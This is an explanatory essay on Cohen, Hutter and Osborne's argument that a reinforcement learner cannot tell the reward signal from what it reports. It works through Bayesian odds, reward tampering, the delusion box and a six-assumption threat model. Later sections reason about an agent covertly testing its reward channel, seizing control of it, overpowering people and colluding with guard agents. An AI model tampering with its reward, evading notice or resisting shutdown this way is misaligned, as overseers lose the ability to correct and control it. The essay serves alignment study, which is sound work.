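# Message versus referent: why observed rewards cannot show what the reward was meant to track

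## What a reward signal is and how an agent learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from a stream of numbers called rewards. Higher rewards mark better outcomes, and the agent adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as it can. Such programs have beaten people at chess and Go and helped design nuclear fusion reactors.

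A reward is supposed to report that something in the world is as the designers want it. They send a high number when it is, and the agent has to work out what that something is. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself was what satisfied the designers, and that no observation can refute this conclusion. They also argued that, given a few further assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would then interfere with the machinery that supplies its rewards. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the reasoning step by step in a long podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

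### The loop of action, observation and reward

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for a general audience by Cohen and Marcus Hutter in The Conversation, describes an early version of the problem. In 1933, the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments and a line of patients should assign the treatments to cure the most people. Each choice of treatment is an action and each cure is a reward. The doctor does not know at first how the choice of treatment affects cures, and has to find out while treating people.

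Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the modern form. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives some representation of the state of its environment and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward, which is a real number, along with a new state. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describe the same loop purely as an exchange of signals. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. One of their toy examples has four possible perceptions: cold with a reward of 0.0, warm with 1.0, hot with 0.3 and roasting with 0.0. An agent that works a heater in such a place might accumulate the record "cold, 0.0, turn up, warm, 1.0, turn up, hot, 0.3". In symbols the history runs

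o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ …

with o for observations, r for rewards and a for actions. Apart from whatever the designers built in, this string is all the agent has to go on.

Its aim is to maximise expected future reward, meaning the rewards still to come, averaged over the ways the future might go according to their probability. The usual practice is to discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which also keeps the sum finite:

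V = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], where Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent plans. Delaying a reward by a hundred steps reduces its weight to about 0.003% of the original if γ = 0.9, but only to about 90% if γ = 0.999. Cohen's argument concerns patient agents, which will give up some reward now for a secure supply later.

Legg and Hutter considered alternatives to conveying a goal through a number. Designers could build the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only that one goal. They could explain the goal in words, but then the agent would need a good command of language. Language models have since weakened this second objection, though perhaps less than one might think. Cohen points out in the interview that a designer who types "make the world better" into a computer still has to decide where that string enters the procedure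 that selects actions. He had seen no convincing proposal for this, though he allowed that one might exist. He also notes that ChatGPT learned partly from a reward signal.

Legg and Hutter chose to add a communication channel with the simplest possible content, a signal of how good the agent's current situation is. This fixes the agent's goal as maximising reward but leaves open what earns it. Anything could earn reward, and the agent has to discover what does.

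Textbook treatments place the calculation of reward outside the agent. The study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* give the standard reason, which is that the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This is a modeling convention, and it doesn't prevent a machine that can reach its own sensors from changing its reward. Legg and Hutter observed that an agent in complete control of its rewards could give itself the maximum forever. They wrote that the most accurate picture would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues the reward, but for their own purposes they treated that system as part of the environment. Much of what follows comes from treating the two separately.

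### Why the agent has to guess

To choose actions well, an agent needs to predict their results, which it does with a world model. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) defines a world model as a function that takes the history so far and a possible next action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Because a world model predicts reward, it contains, at least implicitly, an account of where reward comes from. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the 2022 paper, describes world models as answers to the question of how actions cause rewards.

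For some tasks, the designers can write the world model themselves. A chess program can have the rules in its code. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also started with the rules and only had to learn how to play well. The opponent was the only unknown, which DeepMind handled by having the program play against itself. Cohen prefers to call this optimal control, because in reinforcement learning in the full sense, the agent also has to learn what its actions do.

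Nobody has the corresponding code for the real world, so an agent must build its world model, including the part about reward, from its own history if it is to do useful work there.

Cohen illustrates the point with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To score well, it must use the first few rounds to form and test hypotheses about what earns points, and the remaining rounds to exploit whichever hypothesis held up. Experience of earlier games helps (a shiny yellow disc is probably a coin), but occasionally a game will leave real doubt about what the player is meant to do. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen repeats the 2022 paper's example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. The agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it could form hypotheses about the source of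 the depression at least as well as the therapist.

The first assumption of the 2022 argument is that a sufficiently advanced agent will generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. So if people can think of a possible explanation for where reward comes from, the agent can too. Cohen grants that this assumption has a limit, since a program may perform a narrow task very well without explicitly reasoning about what it ought to be doing.

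### The box, the camera and the wire

In Cohen's central example, the designers have a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. No such box exists, and how it would work does not matter. Cohen includes it to assume away every difficulty in judging what is good, such as the problem that a reward based on gross domestic product would miss a great deal that people care about.

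The natural plan is to show this number to an agent, let it learn how its actions change the number, and have it pick the actions that raise the number. To get the number into the computer, the designers point a camera at the display. A character-recognition program turns the camera's picture of the digits into a number, and a wire carries that number to the agent as its reward. If the world improves and the display goes from 0.61 to 0.64, the picture changes, the program returns 0.64, the wire carries 0.64, and the agent's learning rule receives a reward of 0.64.

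The agent's world model could predict that the next reward will be the number the box displays, or that it will be the number in the camera's picture. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two predictions have agreed at every step, so the agent has no reason, based on its history, to drop either.

The *referent* is the state of the world that the designers meant the reward to report, here how good the world is. The *message* is the physical signal that carries the report, at any point between its source and the agent. The *reward channel* is the chain of devices (and, in other setups, people) that turns the referent into the number the agent receives, which is the *observed reward*. The value the designers meant to report is the *true reward*, and the agent never sees it directly.

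The referent hypothesis says that reward depends on the referent, and the message hypothesis says that it depends on the signal that arrives. Cohen calls these the "distal" and "proximal" models, respectively, after a related problem in philosophy. The display on the box is itself a physical signal, but the example stipulates that it is never wrong. "Reward equals the number on the box" therefore amounts to the same hypothesis as "reward equals how good the world is", and Cohen treats the first as the distal model.

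The message hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, because the channel has several links and reward could depend on any one of them.

| Link | Reward depends on | How this link could part from the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Display on the box | The number displayed, and so how good the world is | It cannot, by stipulation |
| Camera | The number in the picture | A sheet of paper with another number covers the display |
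| Character recognition | The number the program returns | The program misreads a digit, or someone rewrites it |
| Wire | The number sent to the computer | Another device feeds the wire |
| Memory | The number the computer stores | Something overwrites the memory cell |

Cohen mentions the wire as one more possibility among a whole class. The idea in the last row appeared earlier, in a 2019 paper by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter. They designed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its rewards. They noticed that even there, the agent might suppose that its reward is the one the operator gives or the one the computer has stored. Both kinds of world model could be accurate if nothing had ever tampered with the memory.

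Other ways of giving reward have the same structure. In the Oxford summary's example, an agent gets reward when its camera detects a human smile. The referent is presumably a happy person, the message is the state of the sensor, and the agent can produce the message without the referent by gluing a photograph of a smiling face onto the camera. Someone could also give reward by pressing a button or sending economic data over the internet. Cohen argues in his later essay that any arrangement the designers choose will have a physical implementation, and that an agent learning about an unknown environment can form hypotheses about that implementation.

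### Tampering, and how it differs from a badly chosen reward

An agent tampers with its reward when it changes the observed reward by acting on the channel and not on the referent. Many writers call this wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) cites the best-known case from biology. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep.

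Everitt and his co-authors distinguish two places where an agent can interfere. It can alter the implemented reward function, the software that converts information about the world into a number, or it can alter the information that goes in. In Cohen's example, an agent that rewrites the character-recognition program does the first, and an agent that holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera does the second. Their definition explicitly excludes "gaming" a reward function, where the agent collects unintended reward while the reward process works as designed.

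*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with three cases. The first is a boat-racing game in which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had trained an agent. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, earning a high score while losing every race. The second is an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The third is an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel.

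The 2017 paper treats all of these cases as one problem, a gap between true and observed reward, which makes sense for its purposes. But the boat differs from the others on the question of message and referent, because the game counted the targets correctly and passed on the count. The designers wanted the boat to win but rewarded it for hitting targets, and a reward for finishing first would have fixed its behavior in the lagoon. In the shower case, the short circuit would have produced the maximum reward even if the designers had chosen a flawless standard of housekeeping.

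The boat's kind of failure cannot happen with Cohen's box, because the number on the display is right by assumption. Cohen and Hutter likewise write in The Conversation that the danger does not come from evil or foolish operators who give the wrong rewards at the wrong times. If the agent were convinced that reward depends on the number on the box, it would try to make the world as good as possible. Cohen calls this good behaviour by definition, though he adds that it might involve seeking power to make sure that everything goes well. An agent convinced that reward depends on the camera's picture would have no such reason to improve the world, since it could get a reward of 1 by showing the camera a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it, for as long as nobody took the paper away.

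## Why an undisturbed record fits both hypotheses

An agent that has to guess where its reward comes from can assign a probability to each guess and use Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities as rewards come in. In the case of the magic box, a long run of correct reports then teaches the agent nothing about whether its reward depends on the message or on the referent.

### Why the odds stay where they started

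Let R stand for the referent hypothesis, that each reward equals the number on the box, and M for the message hypothesis, that each reward equals the number in the camera's picture. Let D be the agent's history. Bayes' theorem gives

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

and the same equation with M in place of R. P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the agent gives the hypothesis before it has any data. P(R | D) is the *posterior*, the probability it should give the hypothesis afterwards. P(D | R) is the *likelihood*, meaning how probable this history would be if the hypothesis were true. That leaves P(D), the overall probability of the history, which is usually very hard to evaluate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes. Fortunately it is the same for both hypotheses, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

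P(R | D) / P(M | D) = [P(D | R) / P(D | M)] × [P(R) / P(M)]

In words, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

The history builds up step by step, so the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor for each step. The agent's own actions drop out, because it chooses them on the basis of its history, whichever hypothesis is true. If the two hypotheses also agree about everything the agent sees apart from the reward, the factor for step t is

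P(rₜ | history so far, R) / P(rₜ | history so far, M)

An *undisturbed history* is one in which the channel always reported correctly, so the number on the box always matched the number in the picture. If both hypotheses give that number the same probability at every step, every likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds however long the history is.

Suppose the agent initially considers the referent hypothesis nine times as likely as the message hypothesis, and both hypotheses assign a probability of 0.99 to each observed reward. After a thousand rewards, both likelihoods have fallen to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Their ratio is still 1, so the odds are still 9 to 1, and a million more rewards would not change them.

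The agent does learn other things from such a record. Suppose it initially assigns 90% probability to a third hypothesis, that reward depends on the time of day, 9% to the referent hypothesis and 1% to the message hypothesis. If the time-of-day hypothesis gives each reward that arrives a probability of only 0.5, then after twenty rewards its probability falls to about one in 95,000. The referent hypothesis rises to nearly 90% and the message hypothesis to nearly 10%. Both are about ten times as probable as before, but the record hasn't helped the agent decide between them, because the referent hypothesis is still nine times as probable as the message hypothesis.

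The result requires the two probabilities to be exactly equal. If the message hypothesis assigned each reward a probability of 0.98 and the referent hypothesis assigned 0.99, a thousand rewards would multiply the odds for the referent by more than 25,000. This gap could arise if the agent expected random camera faults that it couldn't see. The message hypothesis would then have to set aside some probability for misreported rewards, the referent hypothesis would not, and every correct report would slightly favour the referent. But the agent can also suppose that reward depends on the picture and that the camera is very reliable. That version of the message hypothesis predicts the rewards almost as well as the referent hypothesis does, and a long run of correct reports should persuade the agent that the camera is reliable. The exact tie is therefore an idealisation, but it is close to true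 for good equipment.

The two hypotheses fit the record equally well because the agent hasn't yet met conditions under which their predictions differ. By the encyclopedia's definition, two hypotheses differ in empirical content if they give some outcome different probabilities under some possible conditions. These two differ because they would predict different rewards if a sheet of paper with another number on it covered the display. Cohen goes a little further in the Hear This Idea interview, where he suggests that if the agent never interrupts the channel, one should call the two models "equally correct".

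People run into the same tie when they teach a machine a concept by example. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a teacher who shows an AI various objects through a webcam and classifies each as a strawberry or not. The teacher means that a real strawberry produced the pixels, but the AI might learn that a certain arrangement of pixels is a strawberry. It might then pursue its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam. Taylor and co-authors (2016) included a version of this problem among eight open research topics, asking how to build systems whose goals concern the state of the environment and not their sensory data. They separately listed the problem of getting a system to notice when its training data leave a classification badly underdetermined. An agent that keeps track of its odds can notice this about its reward, because the odds are still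 9 to 1, as they were at the start, but noticing this doesn't tell it which hypothesis is true.

### No history refutes the message hypothesis

The argument so far covers only histories in which nothing went wrong. No other history could refute the message hypothesis either, but the reason is different. Under that hypothesis, the reward is whatever number the agent receives, and the agent still receives some number if someone covers the display or rewires the computer.

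This protects only the version of the hypothesis about the very end of the channel. "Reward equals the number in the camera's picture" would fail if another device fed the wire, because the agent would then receive rewards that were never in the camera's picture. The version about the wire would still hold in that case, and the version about the computer's memory would hold even if the wire were faulty. A disturbance can rule out hypotheses about the links before it, but at least one message hypothesis always remains.

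By itself, the statement that reward is whatever arrives does not predict any particular number. To plan with it, the agent needs what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls auxiliary hypotheses, which connect a hypothesis to definite outcomes. Here they would be beliefs about what is in front of the camera and what number the camera will read from it. When a prediction fails, the agent can blame these beliefs. For example, it may have expected a reward of 1 because it thought a sheet of paper with a 1 on it covered the display, when the paper had slipped. The agent was wrong about the paper, but the reward it received was still the number the camera read.

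One of Cohen's interviewers asked whether designers could get around the problem by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the difficulty is how to tell it. Suppose they press a button to mark a reward as false. The button's signal also has to reach the computer, so the agent can amend the message hypothesis to say that reward is the number the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. While someone is pressing it, the agent sees no reward, so any prediction fits. The button makes the hypothesis more complicated, which may lower its prior, but doesn't refute it.

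### How the referent hypothesis can fail

Unlike the message hypothesis, the referent hypothesis can lose support when the record is disturbed, at least if it is a prediction of observed reward. Suppose the box displays 0.64 and a sheet of paper with 1.00 written on it blows in front of the camera. The agent receives a reward of 1.00. Under the message hypothesis, this reward had a probability of 0.99. Under the referent hypothesis, a reward of 0.64 had a probability of 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 is shared among the hundred other numbers that a display with two decimals can show. If it is spread evenly, each has a probability of 0.0001. The odds are therefore multiplied by 0.0001/0.99, or 1/9,900, and go from 9 to 1 in favour of the referent hypothesis to 1,100 to 1 against it. The result is the same whether ten or ten million correct reports came before, because those reports did not change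 the odds.

Cohen and Hutter explain in an article for The Conversation, republished by The Decoder, that once the piece of paper has come between the box and the camera, the agent remembers a reward that matched what the camera saw but not what the box displayed. Its past rewards then no longer all match the number on the box.

For this to work, the agent needs some idea of what the box was displaying behind the paper. It cannot see the display, but it should be able to infer from its world model that the world is unlikely to have just become perfect. An agent could still save the referent hypothesis by supposing that the world did become perfect, and the box jumped to 1.00, just as the paper arrived. This explanation is implausible the first time, and becomes less plausible each time the reward again matches whatever someone has written on the paper. The corresponding explanation for saving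 the message hypothesis, that the camera captured something other than what the agent expected, will often be true.

Observed rewards can therefore be strong evidence against the referent hypothesis but only very weak evidence for it, because correct reports barely change the odds and incorrect ones shift them towards the message hypothesis. Character-recognition programs sometimes misread digits, and a misread digit has the same effect as the sheet of paper if the agent can work out the correct digit. The agent may also create a disturbance deliberately, as a test.

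### In what sense the message hypothesis is an error

When the paper covered the display, the message hypothesis predicted the right number, while the referent hypothesis did not. The message hypothesis is wrong only in that the designers meant something else. An agent that adopts it has understood how the reward channel works but not what it is for. Here, a *misidentified hypothesis* is one that predicts observed rewards correctly but is not what the designers meant.

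Most wrong guesses about reward are not like this. Cohen contrasts this case with goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a goal that fitted its training and keeps pursuing it in situations where it no longer fits. His example in the interview is a video game where the player must reach a star. During training the star is always on the right of the screen, so "reach the star" and "go right" earn the same points, and the odds between them stay fixed, as they do for the box and the camera. If a later level puts the star on the left, an agent that goes right earns nothing and can correct itself, as long as it still sees its rewards. Cohen says it should try whichever goal it finds more plausible and immediately update on the result. He expects agents that are too closed-minded to do this to be less capable. He suspects that in some of the published experiments, the agent could not have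 corrected itself because it no longer saw any reward.

More reward data bring the agent closer to what the designers meant in the star example, but further from it in the box example once something has disturbed the channel. An agent that gets better at learning from reward will therefore be less likely to misunderstand the game and more likely to settle on the camera.

### Reward as evidence about a goal

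So far, we have treated the two hypotheses as predictions of the number that will arrive. We can also read them as claims about the agent's goal, with the reward as evidence of that goal, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Under the referent hypothesis, the designers want the world to be good and use the reward to report on it, whereas under the message hypothesis they want the signal itself.

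*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that some texts on reinforcement learning treat the reward signal and the reward function as identical, while in others the signal gives only limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function, which defines the designers' real goals. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx defends the second, evidential view for natural agents, arguing that biological reward signals are evidence about an underlying quantity of value and that the mind tries to optimise that quantity rather than the signal.

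The sheet of paper is not evidence against the referent hypothesis if that hypothesis is a claim about the goal. An agent that holds this hypothesis can still know how cameras work and expect a covered camera to pass on the number on the paper. It therefore also predicts a reward of 1.00 with probability 0.99, so the likelihood ratio is again 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The covered camera gives bad evidence about how good the world is, but it doesn't change what the designers want. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare this kind of self-deception to looking inside a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. The picture doesn't change what is in the fridge or what "milk" means.

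Their paper makes the distinction precise. A state of the world s has a true utility u\*(s), which a person or program observes and reports. The report then passes through a function d, which represents whatever the agent has done to its sensors, and the agent receives r = d(u\*(s)). If the sensors are intact, d leaves the number as it is. The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s.
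- C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. From this follows C(r | s), the probability that state s is really worth r.

The prediction reading is about B and the goal reading is about C. Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C give every reward the same probability wherever the sensors are intact, but the two can differ once the agent has interfered with its sensors. For example, a chess agent that has fixed its sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board can be practically certain of observing a 1, so B(r = 1 | s) is close to 1. But if it has no idea which positions count as wins, and the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, then C(r = 1 | s) is only one third.

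It takes more than calling the reward "evidence" to keep the two apart. Suppose the agent takes every observed reward at face value, as correct information about the state it is in. After observing r in state s, it rules out every utility function that gives s some other value. The expected utility of s is then exactly r, and the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

with the sum running over all states and rewards. An ordinary reward maximiser maximises the same quantity. If this agent fixed its sensor to report 1, it would infer that states with a fixed sensor are worth 1. Everitt and Hutter accept that such an agent is no safer from wireheading than a standard one, and they have to restrict its choice of actions to get a different result.

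Cohen treats the two readings as equivalent. In the interview, he describes reward as an observation that the agent's algorithm takes as evidence about its goal, and argues that what matters is whether the agent can intervene in that observation. The equation above supports him for an agent that takes the evidence at face value. It does not apply to an agent that knows the camera is covered and discounts what it sees.

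But such an agent could not have learned from its rewards that it should discount them. On the goal reading, both hypotheses can include the same account of how the channel works. If they do, no reward favours either one, whether or not something is blocking the camera. The agent's belief that the signal is only a report has to come from its prior or from information other than reward.

### "Never disambiguate" or "a fundamental ambiguity"

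The 2022 paper's abstract has two versions, which differ in how strong their claims are. In the version on the website of the AAAI, the association behind AI Magazine, Cohen and colleagues consider an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". In the version in the British Library's catalogue, they argue that "given a few assumptions" an advanced agent will encounter "a fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal". In both versions, they state that no observation can refute the message hypothesis.

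The odds calculation supports that shared statement on either reading, as long as the hypothesis concerns the end of the channel. The word "never" is harder to defend. If the hypotheses are predictions of observed reward, "never" is false, because an experiment with one sheet of paper can distinguish them and favour the message. Cohen's argument depends on the agent running such an experiment and drawing that conclusion. If the hypotheses are about the goal, "never" is right for an agent whose only evidence is its rewards, though perhaps not for one that can learn about its designers in some other way. Either way, the claim needs conditions, and only the British Library version includes any.

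In the abstract on the AAAI's page, the agent "may conclude" that the sending of the reward was what satisfied the designers, while in the British Library's catalogue it "may hypothesize" this. "Hypothesize" better describes what the derivation shows, because an agent with prior odds of 9 to 1 against the message hypothesis still gives it only a 10% chance after a thousand undisturbed rewards (if it considers only the two hypotheses). To reach the conclusion, the agent would need either a disturbance in the channel or a prior that already leaned towards the message.

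## What the agent learns by interfering with the reward channel

An agent can test whether its reward follows the box or the camera by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera and seeing which number it receives. Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would run such a test if it took little effort, would conclude that its reward follows the camera, and would then try to take lasting control of the camera's input. The prediction that the agent would run the test and reach this conclusion follows fairly directly from probability theory and some assumptions about how the agent reasons, whereas the prediction that it would try to take control depends much more on what the agent is able to do.

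### The experiment with the sheet of paper

Suppose the box displays 0.64. The agent writes 0.20 on a sheet of paper, holds it in front of the camera for one step and then takes it away. The box displayed 0.64 just before and just after, so it very probably displayed 0.64 in between. The agent's reward for that step followed the box if it was 0.64, and the camera's picture if it was 0.20.

The agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the referent hypothesis. Say that a reward of 0.20 has a probability of 0.01 under the referent hypothesis, to allow for mistakes, and 0.99 under the message hypothesis. (This is kinder to the referent hypothesis than the earlier example of the stray sheet, where the 0.01 had to cover a hundred possible wrong numbers.) The agent receives 0.20, and its odds become

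9/1 × 0.01/0.99 = 1/11

One test has cut the probability of the referent hypothesis from 90% to about 8%. A second test with the same result multiplies the odds by 1/99 again, to 1 to 1,089, a probability of less than 0.1%.

Multiplying a second time is justified only if the two results could not have the same innocent explanation. If the agent suspected that a lasting fault in the box had produced the first 0.20, it would learn less from a second 0.20, because the same fault could have produced both. The agent can avoid this problem by writing a different number each time. A faulty box is unlikely to show 0.20 and later 0.57 exactly when the paper shows those numbers.

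Anyone who knows how the equipment is wired can predict the result, because the box's number reaches the computer only through the camera. An interviewer on Hear This Idea noted that an experimenter can change something early in the channel while holding the later links fixed, but not the other way round. The display can go from 0.64 to 0.70 behind the paper without affecting the reward, whereas any change to the number at the end of the channel changes the reward. So if the agent separates the box from the camera, the result will be evidence against the hypothesis that the reward is the box's number.

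The agent cannot learn from the paper test which version of the message hypothesis is right, because every version predicted a reward of 0.20. To tell them apart, the agent would have to interfere further along the channel, for example at the wire.

As with the stray sheet, the result would not influence an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal and already knows what covering the camera does. Cohen's argument therefore applies only to an agent that either tries to predict its observed reward or takes each reward at face value.

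### When a test is worth its cost

A test takes time and may reduce the agent's reward, so the agent has to weigh it against ordinary work. The value of information is how much the agent's expected reward rises because knowing the answer lets it choose better.

Suppose ordinary work earns 0.8 a step. If the message hypothesis is right, the agent could earn 1.0 a step by controlling the channel. It gives that hypothesis a probability of only 0.01, and a test that would settle the matter costs 1 unit of reward. If the agent has N steps left and does not test, it can expect 0.8N. If it tests, it will control the channel when the message hypothesis turns out to be right and go back to work otherwise, which gives

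(0.01 × 1.0 + 0.99 × 0.8) × N − 1 = 0.802N − 1

The test reduces reward by 1 and adds an expected 0.002 per step afterward, so it is worthwhile if the agent has more than 500 steps left. In general, the break-even number of steps is the reward lost to the test divided by the product of the message hypothesis's probability and the gain per step if that hypothesis is true. An agent that gave the message hypothesis a probability of 10% (odds of 9 to 1 against) would break even after 50 steps.

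The agent in this example is 99% sure that the referent hypothesis is right, and it tests anyway. A very lopsided belief combined with a short future can make a test pointless. Cohen's example is an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times as likely as the other and cares only about its next five rewards. With the gain and loss used here, that agent would have to care about its next five billion or so rewards for a test to be worthwhile. Discounting has a similar effect to a short future. The agent that is 99% sure should not test with γ = 0.9, where all future rewards together weigh about as much as ten undiscounted ones, but it should with γ = 0.999, where they weigh as much as a thousand.

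The calculation changes if a test could get the agent shut down permanently. A fixed loss of 1 matters less the further ahead the agent plans, but a chance of losing all later reward matters more, because there is more reward to lose. In the example, an agent that gives the message hypothesis a 1% probability should refuse any test with more than about a 0.25% chance of permanent shutdown, however far ahead it plans. It therefore needs a test that nobody will notice or object to.

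In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says he thinks such tests will usually exist. He reasons that testing is only as demanding as the least demanding test available. It would be difficult only if none of the many things a brilliant agent could do would easily separate the two hypotheses, and he doubts that human operators could close off all of them. He accepts that some agents have too few options. A chess program can choose among perhaps twenty moves at a time, and it is hard to see how it could arrange its pawns to learn about the computer that scores the game.

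### The six assumptions

The 2022 argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in order both in the interview and in the essay.

| Assumption | What it supports | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do | The agent thinks of the message hypothesis | The agent never considers that reward might depend on the signal |
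| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth | The agent tests when a test pays | The agent may leave the question open even when an answer would be valuable |
| 3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the referent hypothesis | The agent takes the message hypothesis seriously enough to test it | The expected gain from a test is too small |
| 4. Tests are possible and cheap | The agent runs the test and adopts the message hypothesis | Ordinary work beats testing |
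| 5. With a rich enough set of actions, an achievement is probably possible if no theoretical argument could rule it out | Some course of action gives the agent lasting control of its reward | Control would pay, but no available action secures it |
| 6. An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | People who try to stop the agent fail | People shut the agent down |

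The first four assumptions concern what the agent comes to believe, and the last two concern what it can do as a result. In the University of Oxford's summary, the final conclusion that the agent would outcompete people for energy also depends on two assumptions.

Rational planning and tests that sacrifice little are less essential to the argument than they appear. They explain why an agent would deliberately test its reward channel, but an accident such as a misread digit can supply the same evidence. An agent that is still learning will stay undecided only if the channel never visibly fails. Cohen expects continual learning to be extremely helpful, so he doubts that many developers would give it up without a good reason.

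In the essay, Cohen estimates how often each assumption might fail among very advanced agents whose developers make no special effort to break it. He allows a 40% chance that the assumption about rational planning fails for at least 40% of these agents, a 25% chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35%, and a 30% chance that the assumption that the agent loses little by testing fails for at least 30%. He deliberately chose figures that favour optimists because he was trying to show that the risk is high even then. But he allows only a 10% chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption. If Cohen is right about the consequences, the argument needs only one advanced agent to behave this way.

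The assumption about a rich set of actions has the weakest support of the six. If nobody can prove a feat impossible, that is some reason to take it seriously, but it does not show that there is a way to do it. One of the interviewers objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard. In the essay, he says that he does not expect human-level AI to pose an existential risk, except by helping to build something more advanced. By "dangerously advanced" he means an agent that could take over the world if it tried, and he admits that the last assumption effectively says that such an agent is a coherent idea. A reader can therefore accept that assumption while doubting that anyone will ever build such an agent.

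People might set other advanced agents to guard the agent. Cohen answers that if those agents also learn from reward, the first four assumptions apply to them too, and each would secure its own reward if it could. A more capable agent could offer to build a helper that guarantees maximum reward for all of them, and none would have a reason to refuse. One interviewer suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting another. Cohen compared this to having two people shoot basketballs from opposite sides of the court and relying on the balls to collide above the hoop every time. Cohen's argument about the offer is persuasive for guards that can gain from it, but less so for guards that do not learn their goals from reward or that care only about the next few rewards.

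### The delusion box

The idea that a reinforcement learner would seize its own reward is older than Cohen's argument. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued this about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which cannot be run on a real computer. Ring and Orseau formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* in 2011.

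Ring and Orseau split the world into an inner environment and a device they called the delusion box. Every observation from the inner environment passes through the box on its way to the agent. The box changes nothing at first, but at each step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace any observation with another. In the magic box and camera example, the sheet of paper is a simple delusion box.

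For an agent that maximises reward, they compared the expected reward with and without the box. Let P be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that the delusion box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. The maximum reward is 1. An agent that tries to use the box gets 1 if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it does not, so it can expect at least P. An agent that does not try gets r̄ if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it does not, so it can expect at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is certainly better once

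P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 83%. The agent may switch before reaching it, because the comparison assumes the worst about using the box and the best about leaving it alone.

That 83% is far above the 1% that was enough to justify a test, because here the agent commits itself to the box without first finding out whether the box exists. Ring and Orseau did not explain how the agent would find out. They assumed it had already explored until P was as high as necessary. Under Cohen's assumptions that the agent plans rationally and that tests sacrifice little reward, the agent has a reason to do that exploration.

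The two arguments also differ in what the agent is unsure about. Ring and Orseau defined their agent's utility as the reward it receives, so it values a faked reward of 1 as much as any other reward of 1, and its only doubt is whether it can fake one. In Cohen's terms, it is convinced of a message hypothesis from the start. Cohen thinks earlier discussions of AI risk were wrong to take this for granted. His agent could start out 90% or 99% sure that reward depends on the state of the world, and the test would still convince it of a message hypothesis.

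Two of the other agents that Ring and Orseau considered also use the box. An agent whose goal is defined in terms of its observations will use the box to fake them if this is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent whose utility comes from predicting its observations correctly will have the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. Its utility is higher the less probable its history was in advance, because an improbable history rules out more of the environments it had considered possible. The delusion box can only return what the agent programmed it to return, so it teaches the agent nothing about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau concluded that the best agent of this kind "will not consistently use the delusion box", though it might use the box a few times to learn how it works. Such an agent could cover the camera with a sheet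 of paper once, but it would have no reason to leave the paper there.

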